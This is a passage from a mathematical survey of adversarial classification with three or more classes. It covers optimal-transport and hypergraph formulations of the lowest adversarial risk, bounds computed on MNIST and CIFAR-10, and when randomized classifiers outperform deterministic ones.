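No threshold can reproduce this result, because accepting with certainty instead of with probability 0.49 would make faking worthwhile again. An applicant's choice depends on how likely it is to succeed, as does the attacker's choice in the 2020 game with a penalty, but the attacker's permitted moves in the classification game do not.

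Geary and Gouk give a general condition under which randomizing helps, which is that the lowest deterministic error is positive and two optimal classifiers have no best response in common. However, their proof assumes that applicants, like attackers, respond in the way that is worst for the lender, which applicants don't always do.

The theorem fails if qualified people also need to change their features to be accepted. Suppose all applicants start at the same point, 90% of them are qualified, and the lender has two classifiers. One accepts only people with certificate A, and the other accepts only people with certificate B. Each certificate costs 1.5. Under either classifier, everyone gets the required certificate and the error is 0.1. If the lender chooses between the classifiers with a fair coin flip, a certificate is worth only 1 on average, so nobody gets one and the lender wrongly rejects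 all qualified applicants. Both of Geary and Gouk's conditions hold, but no mixture of the two classifiers has an error below 0.1.

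## Error limits for three or more classes, 2022 to 2026

With two classes, the lowest adversarial risk is the largest probability mass that we can pair across the classes within a distance of 2ε. With more classes, the attacker can also bring three or more inputs to the same point, and we cannot always tell from the distances between pairs when this is possible.

Suppose three inputs from different classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the attacker can move each input a distance of at most 1. The attacker can bring any two of them together if the sides are at most 2 long, but can bring all three together, at the centre, only if the sides are at most √3 (about 1.73) long. If the sides are 1.9 long, the attacker can bring together any two inputs but not all three.

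*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) gives the lowest adversarial risk for three inputs with weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ that add up to 1. The last column uses weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25.

| Which inputs can meet | Lowest adversarial risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first two | w₂ | 0.35 |
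| Any two, but not all three | 1 − max(w₁, 1/2) | 0.5 |
| All three | 1 − w₁ | 0.6 |

When only pairs can meet, the attacker splits the mass of each input so that the two classes at each meeting point have equal mass. In the example, classes 1 and 2 each send 0.25 to one point, classes 1 and 3 each send 0.15 to another, and classes 2 and 3 each send 0.10 to the last. Every classifier then misclassifies at least half of the mass. The defender can guarantee an error of 1/2 by flipping a fair coin between two classes wherever the attacker could bring both. If one class has more than half of the weight, the defender does better by naming that class every time.

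### A generalized barycentre

For the general problem, García Trillos and colleagues begin with an attacker who commits first. Let P₁, …, P_K be the distributions of the K classes, each weighted by its frequency, and let Q₁, …, Q_K be the perturbed versions that the attacker chooses. The defender's best reply is to label each point with the class that has the most mass there. The probability of a correct label is then the total mass of Λ, the smallest distribution of mass that is at least as large as every Qᵢ everywhere. The attacker wants Λ to be as small as possible, so the max-min value is

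$$1-\min_{\Lambda,\,Q_1,\dots,Q_K}\big\{|\Lambda| :\ \Lambda\ge Q_i\ \text{ for every } i\big\},$$

where |Λ| is the total mass. This is a generalized barycentre problem. An ordinary Wasserstein barycentre is the distribution onto which we can move several given distributions at the lowest total cost. In the generalized problem the classes may have different masses, and each one needs to fill only part of Λ.

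We can also describe an attack by the groups of inputs that it brings together. A group contains at most one input from each class, and all its inputs must be within ε of a common point. For each set A of classes, let π_A describe the groups with one input from every class in A. The attacker's problem becomes

$$\min_{\{\pi_A\}}\ \sum_{A}|\pi_A|\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{A\ni i}(\pi_A)_i=P_i\ \text{ for every class } i,$$

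where (π_A)ᵢ is the distribution of the class-i inputs in those groups. The constraint makes the groups use up all of the data. This is a multimarginal transport problem, because one plan can couple up to K distributions instead of the usual two.

A group of any size counts only once, because a classifier can be right about only one class at any point. With two classes, pairing two inputs therefore lowers the attacker's total by one unit of mass, which gives the earlier formula again.

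The attacker can sometimes cause more errors by forming smaller groups than by grouping as many classes as possible. Suppose the budget is 1 and six equally likely inputs lie in a plane. Three inner inputs, one from each of three classes, are evenly spaced around the origin at a distance of 0.5. Each has an outer input from a different class directly behind it, 2 units further from the origin, and each class has one outer input. If the attacker moves all the inner inputs to the origin, each outer input is left in a group of its own, so there are four groups and the defender is right with probability 4/6. If the attacker instead pairs each inner input with the outer one behind it, there are three groups and the probability falls to 3/6.

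### The dual problem and the optimal classifier

The dual of the grouping problem describes the defender's side:

$$\max_{g_1,\dots,g_K}\ \sum_i\int g_i\,dP_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{i\in A}g_i(x_i)\le 1$$

for every set A of classes and every group of inputs xᵢ that the attacker can bring together. We can read gᵢ(x) as the probability that the defender correctly labels a class-i input at x, whatever the attacker does. The constraint is necessary because the label probabilities at the common point add up to 1.

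Conversely, any non-negative functions gᵢ that satisfy the constraints define a classifier. At a point x′, label i gets a probability equal to the largest value of gᵢ among the class-i inputs within ε of x′, or 0 if there are none. The inputs that supply these values can all reach x′, so they form a group and the probabilities add up to at most 1. The defender can assign any remaining probability to any label. The first published version of this formula could give negative probabilities, and García Trillos and colleagues later corrected it.

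They proved that the two problems have the same value and that min-max equals max-min. They first replaced the hard budget with a bounded cost that rises gradually with distance, then applied Sion's theorem to this easier problem, and finally let the cost approach the hard budget.

### Equilibria for any number of classes

For finite data sets, the dual solution and the best grouping form an equilibrium. For general distributions with a hard budget, it was unclear whether the formula gave a measurable classifier. In *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023), García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim again approximated the hard budget with gradual costs and showed that the optimal classifier stays Borel measurable in the limit. The game therefore has an equilibrium in Euclidean space for any number of classes.

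The defender's strategy in this equilibrium is a classifier that outputs probabilities. A deterministic classifier may not achieve the same risk when there are more than two classes. For two classes, the theorem does yield an optimal deterministic classifier, because thresholding the probability of one label at almost any level is optimal. This classifier is Borel measurable, whereas Awasthi and colleagues looked for one among the universally measurable sets, which are a larger collection.

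Bungert and colleagues' two-class method is hard to extend because it would adjust each label's probability separately, and with several labels the adjusted probabilities could add up to more than 1. Their attacker could make only moves strictly shorter than the budget ε. García Trillos and colleagues show that excluding moves of length exactly ε changes the lowest risk at no more than countably many budgets. An attacker limited to moves shorter than ε is at least as strong as one with any smaller budget, so the exclusion can change the lowest risk only at a budget where that risk jumps. The lowest risk never falls as the budget grows and stays between 0 and 1, so it has at most countably many jumps.

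### The conflict hypergraph

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, independently found the same solution for finite data sets. They started from the two-class graph of Bhagoji and colleagues, in which an edge joins two inputs that the attacker can move to the same point. Their conflict hypergraph uses hyperedges, which can join any number of inputs. It has a hyperedge for every group of inputs from different classes that the attacker can move to a common point, including groups of one.

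Let pᵢ be the weight of input i, and let qᵢ be the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst attack. The lowest adversarial risk is 1 minus the value of the linear program

$$\max_q\ \sum_i p_i\,q_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad q_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i\in e}q_i\le 1\ \text{ for every hyperedge } e.$$

*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* identifies this as a fractional set packing problem. If every qᵢ must be 0 or 1, it becomes the problem for deterministic classifiers.

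The attack comes from the dual program, which assigns an amount z_e to each hyperedge:

$$\min_z\ \sum_e z_e\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad z_e\ge 0,\quad \sum_{e\ni i}z_e\ge p_i\ \text{ for every input } i.$$

In the example with six inputs, the attacker can set z_e to 1/6 for each of the three pairs, which totals 1/2. The defender can set qᵢ to 1 for the outer inputs and 0 for the inner ones, which also gives 1/2. Since the two totals are equal, both choices are optimal.

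If an optimal attack covers an input by more than its weight, every optimal classifier always misclassifies that input under the attack. For example, suppose three inputs have weights 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and the attacker can move all three to the same point. An optimal attack then places an amount of 0.4 on the hyperedge that joins them. This exceeds the weights of the last two inputs, so the best classifier always predicts the first class.

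### Making the program smaller

The linear program has one constraint per hyperedge, and there may be too many hyperedges to list. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, so there are about 10³⁷ ways to choose at most one image from each class. Most of these groups cannot meet if the budget is small. In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) therefore build larger groups from smaller ones. Three images can meet only if every two of them can, so most triples never need checking.

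Truncation goes further and ignores all hyperedges with more than m inputs. Removing constraints can only raise the maximum accuracy, so the lower bound on error may be too low but is still valid. Dai and colleagues describe the truncated problem as a game in which the attacker must also give the classifier a list of m labels that includes the right one. The classifier can ignore the list, so the list cannot raise the lowest possible error.

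García Trillos and colleagues also bound the error from truncation. We can replace a group of k inputs with k overlapping groups of m inputs, each with 1/m of the original mass. This still covers every input fully but makes the total mass k/m times as large. Suppose an optimal attack has no groups larger than three, and its groups of three have a total mass of 0.02. Keeping only pairs then lowers the bound by at most 0.02 · (3/2 − 1) = 0.01.

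Truncation is less accurate at large budgets. Setting every qᵢ to 1/m satisfies all the remaining constraints, so the bound cannot exceed 1 − 1/m. With pairs alone (m = 2), this limit is 1/2, but the true minimum error for ten equally frequent classes can be as high as 0.9.

Entropic regularization adds a penalty that favours spreading the mass over many groups. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves the penalized problem by giving each input a factor and repeatedly rescaling the factors until the groups use the right amount of each input. The resulting attack plan is usually not quite optimal, so it gives a lower bound on the risk. The bound approaches the exact value as the penalty shrinks.

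In their 2022 paper, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim used this algorithm on four-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For n data points and K classes, the known guarantees on its running time grow at least as fast as n^K, which is 10¹² for 1,000 images in four classes. García Trillos and colleagues warn that general-purpose algorithms may be too slow for more than four classes. The 2024 version speeds up the algorithm by combining it with truncation and considering only groups that can meet.

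Column generation is a standard technique for linear programs that are too large to write out. It solves a smaller program with only a few hyperedges, then looks for a missing hyperedge on which the qᵢ add up to more than 1. If there is one, the method adds it and solves the program again. Suppose three equally likely inputs can all meet, and the program starts with only the pairs. Each qᵢ is then 1/2, so the three add up to 3/2. Adding the missing hyperedge raises the bound from 1/2 to 2/3. The answer is exact once no missing hyperedge violates its constraint, and stopping early still gives a valid lower bound. However, the search for a violated constraint can be slow.

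### Bounds for digits and photographs

Dai and colleagues computed bounds for changes of limited Euclidean length. They first used three classes with 1,000 training images each, from MNIST and from CIFAR-10. Hyperedges of size three made no difference until the lowest risk exceeded about 0.4.

They compared the bounds with the error of networks trained using TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness. On CIFAR-10 images of planes, birds and ships, the error under attack stayed near 0.6 or above at an attack budget where the lowest possible risk was close to 0. A classifier that always answers "plane" has an error of 0.67, so training achieved very little at that budget. Larger networks reduced the error slightly at small budgets but not at larger ones. The gap between the networks' error and the lowest possible risk was much wider than in earlier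 work with two classes.

With all ten classes and the full training sets, the exact program was too large to solve. But at small budgets, truncating it to groups of two, three or four gave nearly the same bound in each case. For a budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the bound.

To see whether still larger groups might matter, they also computed an upper bound on the lowest risk. The method puts the inputs in random order and keeps each one that comes before all the inputs it conflicts with. No two of the kept inputs conflict, so some classifier can label them all correctly under any attack. An input with d conflicts is kept with probability 1/(d + 1). Dai and colleagues improved this estimate by favouring inputs with a high qᵢ in the truncated program. The upper and lower bounds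 stayed close until the budget reached about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Above those budgets, the upper bound rose sharply, so the exact minimum is much less certain.

A faster method uses only the lowest risk for each pair of classes. Suppose there are four equally frequent classes, and the lowest risk is 0.3 for classes 1 and 2, 0.1 for 3 and 4, 0.2 for 1 and 3, 0.25 for 2 and 4, and 0 for the other pairs. If the classifier receives a hint showing whether an input belongs to the pair 1 and 3 or the pair 2 and 4, its lowest risk is the average of 0.2 and 0.25, or 0.225. The risk without this hint is therefore at least 0.225. The other ways of pairing the classes give weaker bounds.

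On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues found this method much less accurate than truncation to pairs of images. Its hint can depend only on the class, while in the truncated game the attacker can choose the most confusing alternative for each image, such as a dog for one cat and a deer for another.

They also compared their bounds with the best certified models on a public leaderboard. A certified model comes with a proof that no permitted attack can change its answer on the images counted as robustly correct.

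| Data | Budget | Error of best certified model | Lower bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0.27 | 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0 |

These gaps may overstate how much the models could gain from better training, because the bounds are for the training images, while leaderboards normally score models on new ones. The TRADES comparison is more direct evidence of a training problem, because Dai and colleagues tested how well the networks fitted their training data.

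### Cross-entropy and other losses

These bounds are for the 0-1 loss, but most networks train on cross-entropy. In their 2025 paper, García Trillos and García Trillos extended the transport formulation to general convex losses. If the loss β(q) depends only on the probability q of the correct label and never rises with q, the defender's problem for finite data becomes

$$\min_q\ \sum_i p_i\,\beta(q_i)$$

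with the same constraints as before. For cross-entropy, β(q) is −log q. This is never less than 1 − q, so the old bounds are valid for cross-entropy but usually too low. For three equally likely inputs that can meet only in pairs, the 0-1 bound is 0.5 and the cross-entropy bound is log 2, or 0.69. If all three can meet, the bounds are 0.67 and log 3, or 1.10. García Trillos and García Trillos also obtained higher bounds in their numerical experiments.

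The two losses can lead to quite different classifiers. Suppose the inputs have weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and can meet only in pairs. Under the 0-1 loss, the best classifier always predicts the first class, so the values of q are 1, 0 and 0. Under cross-entropy, a q of 0 would make the loss infinite, and the best values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4.

To build the optimal classifier for cross-entropy, we store log qᵢ for each input. The score of a class at a point x′ is the largest value stored for any of its inputs within ε of x′. We then convert the scores to probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum, as the last layer of most neural networks does. Cross-entropy is strictly convex, but the optimal classifier need not be unique, because labels at points the attacker cannot reach do not affect the risk.

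In the attacker's problem, the requirement that Λ be at least as large as every Qᵢ becomes a penalty. For cross-entropy, the penalty resembles the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the best Λ is the sum of the Qᵢ. The attacker then maximizes the remaining uncertainty about the label, as in Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem for two classes.

### How much a sample can tell us

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, studied how the lowest adversarial risk varies from one random sample to another.

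They proved a central limit theorem for any number of classes, assuming that the dual problem has a unique solution. As the sample size n grows, √n times the difference between the sample minimum and its expected value approaches a normal distribution. The sample minimum then varies roughly like 1 minus the average of the optimal values gᵢ(x) over the sample. If these values lie between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the minimum is at most about 0.5/√n, or 0.005 for 10,000 inputs. The variance includes terms that link the classes, because a sample with more inputs from one class has fewer from the others.

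The theorem does not quantify how far the expected sample minimum is below the true minimum, and this bias can be much larger than the random variation. Kim and Kwon's other central limit theorem compares the sample with the true distribution, but only for a smoothed version of the problem. It therefore supports confidence intervals for the smoothed risk, which may differ from the original risk.

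For two classes, in a game where the attacker incurs a transport cost, they proved that the dual solution and the robust classifier are unique when both classes have densities and connected supports, except that the dual solution may shift by constants in a special case. Frank's example with uniform inputs from −1 to 1 meets both conditions on the data but has many optimal classifiers under a hard budget, so the uniqueness result cannot extend to hard budgets without further assumptions.

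Kim and Kwon's analysis uses the regularity of the cost, so a hard budget is difficult to handle because its cost jumps from 0 to infinity. In their example, three inputs can only just reach a common point. If one input moves away by an arbitrarily small amount, it can no longer meet either of the others, and with equal weights the lowest adversarial risk drops from 2/3 to 1/3.

Under their assumptions, Kim and Kwon also proved that the optimal attack is unique for any number of classes, and that optimal classifiers and attacks computed from samples converge to those for the true distribution. Their guarantees on the necessary sample size depend on how fast a random sample approaches its distribution in Wasserstein distance. For n samples in d > 2 dimensions, this distance typically shrinks like n^(−1/d). Halving it in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as much data, so such guarantees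 have little practical use for images unless the data have a much simpler structure.

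## When randomization helps with three or more classes, 2022 to 2025

With two classes and no limit on the classifier, we can convert any randomized classifier into a deterministic one that is at least as robust, by the threshold theorem of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues. With three or more classes, such a deterministic classifier may not exist. For finite data, we can measure the difference in robustness by solving two versions of the same optimization problem.

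In the linear program over the conflict hypergraph, qᵢ is the probability that the classifier labels input i correctly under the worst attack. A deterministic classifier either withstands every attack on an input or it doesn't, so each of its qᵢ is 1 or 0. This restriction turns the program into a set packing problem, in which the defender chooses a set of inputs with the largest total weight such that no hyperedge contains two of them.

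Dai and colleagues point out that only conflicts between pairs matter in the restricted problem. If no two chosen inputs conflict, all chosen inputs within ε of a given point have the same label, and the classifier can give the point that label.

The randomization gap is the best deterministic adversarial risk minus the best randomized one. If pᵢ is the weight of input i, it equals

$$\max_{q_i\in[0,1]}\sum_i p_i\,q_i\;-\;\max_{q_i\in\{0,1\}}\sum_i p_i\,q_i ,$$

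where the qᵢ on each hyperedge may add up to at most 1 in both problems. The gap is never negative, because the values 0 and 1 are also available to a randomized classifier.

### Three inputs and a ring of five

In the earlier triangle with sides of 1.9 and a budget of 1, the attacker can move any two inputs to the same point, but not all three. If the inputs are equally likely, flipping a coin between two classes wherever their inputs can meet gives the lowest randomized risk, 1/2. The best deterministic classifier protects only one input and has a risk of 2/3, so the gap is 1/6. García Trillos et al. and Dai et al. found this example independently.

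We can get the same risk by mixing two poor classifiers. Where the attacker can move inputs from two classes to the same point, classifier A chooses class 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1. Classifier B makes the opposite choices. Each classifier rejects every class in one of these pairings, so the attacker can fool either one on every input, and both have an adversarial risk of 1. But no single move fools both, so choosing between them with a coin flip gives a risk of 1/2.

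A threshold cannot reproduce this result. Wherever an adversary can move two inputs to the same point, two labels each have probability 1/2. A threshold below 1/2 selects both labels, and a threshold above 1/2 selects neither. However we break the ties, the resulting deterministic classifier protects at most one input.

The gap remains if we replace each isolated point with a small cloud of radius 0.04, even if the clouds have densities. The attacker can still move any two inputs from different clouds to a common point, and no point is within reach of all three clouds, so the risks are still 2/3 and 1/2. The advantage of randomizing depends on the attacker having only one attempt. With two attempts against fresh coin flips, the attacker succeeds with probability 3/4, and always giving the same label is better.

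The best deterministic classifier protects the heaviest input, and a randomized classifier can do better only if that input has less than half the weight. Randomizing also helps only for budgets from 0.95 to about 1.10. Above that range, the adversary can move all three inputs to the same point, and the best randomized risk rises to 2/3, the same as the best deterministic risk.

A gap can also arise without three mutually conflicting inputs. Suppose five equally likely inputs lie at the corners of a regular pentagon with sides of 1.9, and the budget is again 1. The diagonals are about 3.07 long, so each input conflicts only with its two neighbours. Any three inputs include a pair of neighbours, so a deterministic classifier can protect at most two, and its risk is at least 3/5. A randomized classifier can set every qᵢ to 1/2, for a risk of 1/2. No randomized classifier can do better, because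 the attacker can split each input's mass in half and move one half to meet mass from each neighbour.

*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025) analyses this example with each input in its own class. But three classes are enough if we label the inputs 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 around the ring.

| Equally likely inputs | Best deterministic risk | Best randomized risk | Gap |
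|---|---|---|---|
| Three, of which any two can meet but not all | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Three, which can all meet | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Ring of four | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ring of five | 3/5 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Ring of seven | 4/7 | 1/2 | 1/14 |

In a ring with an even number of inputs, a deterministic classifier can protect half of them by protecting every other one. In a ring with an odd number of inputs, n, it can protect only (n − 1)/2. This is half an input short of n/2, so the gap, as a share of all inputs, shrinks as the ring grows.

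### Which data can have a gap

To separate the two causes, the 2025 paper in effect considers a stronger attacker, who can bring together any group of mutually conflicting inputs even if no point is within reach of all of them. This power makes no difference against deterministic classifiers, because only pairs matter for them. But it can raise the lowest randomized risk, from R_rand to some higher value R_strong. If R_det is the best deterministic risk, then

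$$\text{gap}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{strong}}-R_{\text{rand}})}_{\text{missing meeting points}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{det}}-R_{\text{strong}})}_{\text{imperfect conflict graph}} .$$

Neither part can be negative. In the triangle, the stronger attacker can bring all three inputs together, so R_strong is 2/3 and missing meeting points account for the whole gap. In the ring of five, no three inputs all conflict with one another, so R_strong is still 1/2 and the whole gap comes from the conflict graph.

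The conflict graph has an edge between every two conflicting inputs. It is perfect if it contains no hole or anti-hole with an odd number of vertices. A hole is a ring of at least four vertices with no other edges between them. An anti-hole has edges exactly where a hole has none.

The odd anti-hole with five vertices is also a ring of five. In the seven-vertex anti-hole, each input conflicts with the four that are not its neighbours on the ring. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two neighbouring inputs, so its risk is at least 5/7. No more than three inputs can all conflict with one another, so a randomized classifier can set every qᵢ to 1/3 even against the stronger attacker, for a risk of 2/3. The gap is therefore at least 1/21.

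The main theorem of *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* takes a finite set of labelled inputs and a budget. It states that some choice of weights gives a positive gap if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- some group of mutually conflicting inputs has no common meeting point;
- the conflict graph is not perfect.

A missing meeting point is enough for randomization to help. Suppose every two of m inputs conflict, but at most k of the m inputs can meet at once, with k smaller than m. If the inputs share the weight equally, a deterministic classifier can protect only 1/m of the weight. A randomized classifier can set every qᵢ to 1/k, which gives a gap of at least 1/k − 1/m. The gap changes continuously with the weights, so some gap remains when the other inputs have tiny weights.

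The rest of the proof uses a known theorem about the stronger attacker's linear program, which has one constraint for each maximal group of mutually conflicting inputs. That program has an optimal solution of zeros and ones for every choice of weights exactly when the graph is perfect.

For a given set of weights, satisfying one of the conditions does not guarantee a gap. A triangle in which one input has half the total weight satisfies the condition on meeting points but has no gap. A ring of five has a gap only if every pair of non-neighbouring inputs has less than half the total weight. The theorem is more useful for ruling out a gap, because if neither condition holds, some deterministic classifier is as good as any randomized one, whatever the weights.

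### Two classes and limits on each pixel value

With two classes, inputs conflict only with inputs from the other class, so the conflict graph is bipartite. Every ring alternates between the classes and has an even number of inputs, which rules out odd holes. Odd anti-holes with seven or more vertices are also ruled out, because they contain three mutually conflicting inputs, which would need three classes. The graph is therefore perfect. The largest groups of mutually conflicting inputs are pairs, and every conflicting pair has a meeting point by definition. So both parts of the gap are zero, which agrees with the matching formula of Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal.

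The ℓ∞ norm, used in most experiments on photographs, limits the change to each coordinate separately. Under this norm, too, any group of mutually conflicting inputs has a meeting point that all of them can reach. In each coordinate, the inputs' smallest and largest values are at most 2ε apart, so the value halfway between them is within ε of every input's value. Choosing this value in every coordinate gives the meeting point.

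Under this norm, the gap is zero whenever the conflict graph is perfect. Three mutually conflicting inputs therefore have no gap, but a ring of five can have one. For example, with a budget of 1, the points (0, 0), (2, 0), (2.5, 2), (1, 3) and (−0.5, 1.5) form such a ring.

### How large the gap can be

The triangle generalizes to K classes with one input each. The inputs are equally likely and lie at the K unit vectors (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on. Every two inputs are √2 apart, so with a Euclidean budget of 1/√2 any two can just meet. Three can meet only if the budget is at least √(2/3). At the smaller budget, a deterministic classifier protects one input and has a risk of 1 − 1/K, while a classifier that flips a coin wherever two inputs can meet has a risk of 1/2, so the gap is 1/2 − 1/K.

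The table shows what happens with ten classes as the budget grows.

| Budget | Inputs that can meet at once | Best deterministic risk | Best randomized risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.707 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.707 to 0.816 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.816 to 0.866 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 0.866 to 0.894 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.949 and above | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

No finite data set with K classes can have a gap above 1/2 − 1/K. To prove this, we keep only the constraints on pairs. By a standard result on such programs, some optimal solution uses only the values 0, 1/2 and 1. Let z be the total weight of the inputs with value 0, and h that of the inputs with value 1/2. Dropping constraints can only help the defender, so the true randomized risk is at least z + h/2.

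An input with value 1 can conflict only with inputs with value 0. A deterministic classifier can therefore protect all the inputs with value 1, together with the heaviest class among those with value 1/2. That class has at least h/K of the weight, so the deterministic risk is at most z + (1 − 1/K)h. The gap is then at most (1/2 − 1/K)h, and comparing the two risks gives

$$R_{\text{det}}\ \le\ \Big(2-\frac2K\Big)R_{\text{rand}} .$$

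For two classes the factor is 1, so the gap is again zero. For ten classes the factor is 1.8, and the unit vectors attain it. The inequality also keeps the gap small whenever the best randomized risk is small.

The unit vectors are a rather artificial data set, with a single input in each class. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* therefore also constructs data with many inputs per class, for both the ℓ∞ and Euclidean norms. It uses Chung, Cleve and Dagum's 1993 method, which joins six copies of a graph into a larger one. Each round multiplies the number of vertices by six but the size of the largest conflict-free set by at most four. If the original graph has no three mutually connected vertices, neither does the new one.

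Starting from the ring of five, t rounds give 5 · 6ᵗ inputs, of which a deterministic classifier can protect at most 2 · 4ᵗ. A randomized classifier can still set every qᵢ to 1/2. With equal weights, the gap is therefore at least

$$\frac12-\frac25\Big(\frac23\Big)^t .$$

After three rounds there are 1,080 inputs and the gap is at least 0.38. The bound for K classes implies that a gap this large requires at least nine classes.

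To turn the graph into data under the ℓ∞ norm, we can give each input its own coordinate, where its value is 0. Its value in another input's coordinate is 1.8ε if the two should conflict and 2.2ε if they should not. Conflicting inputs are then 1.8ε apart, which is within 2ε, and all other pairs are 2.2ε apart. We then assign classes so that no two conflicting inputs share one. The 1,080 inputs need 1,080 coordinates, fewer than the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, but nothing suggests that real photographs conflict in this pattern.

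### Computing the gap

The 2025 paper proves that deciding whether the gap is at least a given number is co-NP-complete. A negative answer always has a short proof, which is a deterministic classifier good enough to bring the gap below that number, but no efficient algorithm can always find the answer unless P = NP. The best deterministic risk is hard to compute, while linear programming finds the best randomized risk efficiently if the hyperedges are listed. An efficient test for the size of the gap would therefore also solve set packing, which is NP-hard.

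The formal proof starts from an arbitrary hypergraph instead of a data set. Constructing data from graphs extends the result to data sets, because set packing remains NP-hard on triangle-free graphs. In this argument, the dimension and the number of classes may grow with the data, so it does not show that the problem is hard for ten classes of photographs.

Checking the two conditions in the main theorem takes polynomial time. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* conjectures that no condition that can be checked in polynomial time is both necessary and sufficient for a positive gap. A defender who wants a deterministic classifier can still efficiently compute the solution with values 0, 1/2 and 1 and build a classifier from it whose risk is at most 2 − 2/K times the lowest randomized risk.

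### Evidence from images

The 2025 paper has no experiments. The closest available measurement of the gap between deterministic and randomized classifiers on real images comes from bounds that Dai and colleagues computed in 2023. Their upper bound applies to the best deterministic classifier and their lower bound to randomized ones, so the gap is at most the difference between the bounds, which was small except at large budgets. Dai and colleagues therefore expect the gap to be small at the budgets used in practice.

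For three classes, the inequality between the two risks also implies that the gap is at most a third of the lowest randomized risk. Dai and colleagues calculated this risk exactly for all the MNIST training images of the digits 1, 4 and 7.

| Budget | Lowest randomized risk | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.0045 | 0.0015 |
| 2.5 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| 3.0 | 0.110 | 0.037 |
| 3.5 | 0.259 | 0.086 |

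These limits allow for the worst arrangement of conflicts, so the actual gaps may be much smaller.

At larger budgets, the gap on images is unknown. Many of the optimal qᵢ that Dai and colleagues found at these budgets were close to 1/2, as in the triangle and the ring of five, but this does not prove that there is a gap. If two inputs with equal weights conflict only with each other, setting both values to 1/2 is optimal, and so is protecting one input completely.

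Dai and colleagues also tested artificial data with 1,000 points from each of three Gaussian clusters in the plane. They compared the lowest randomized risk with the lower of the risks of two deterministic classifiers, one that divides the plane into three sectors and one that always gives the same label. The two risks matched up to a budget of 2.5 for clusters with variance 0.05, and up to 2.3 for variance 0.5. At larger budgets the randomized optimum was lower, with most of its qᵢ around 1/2. Other deterministic classifiers might do better than these two, so the benefit of randomization may be smaller than this difference.

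García Trillos and colleagues (2024) call using classifiers that output probabilities "typically unavoidable" in adversarial problems with several classes. It is unavoidable in a general existence proof, since no deterministic classifier reaches the lowest risk in the triangle example. The image results suggest that randomization matters much less at small budgets. Kim and Kwon's 2026 theorems also let the defender output probabilities, so their sampling results concern the randomized risk and do not estimate the gap between it and the deterministic risk.

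Randomizing between trained networks can still help when the gap is small, because the gap compares the best classifiers of any kind. In a restricted class, mixing can help even with two labels, as it did for the linear classifiers g₁ and g₂.
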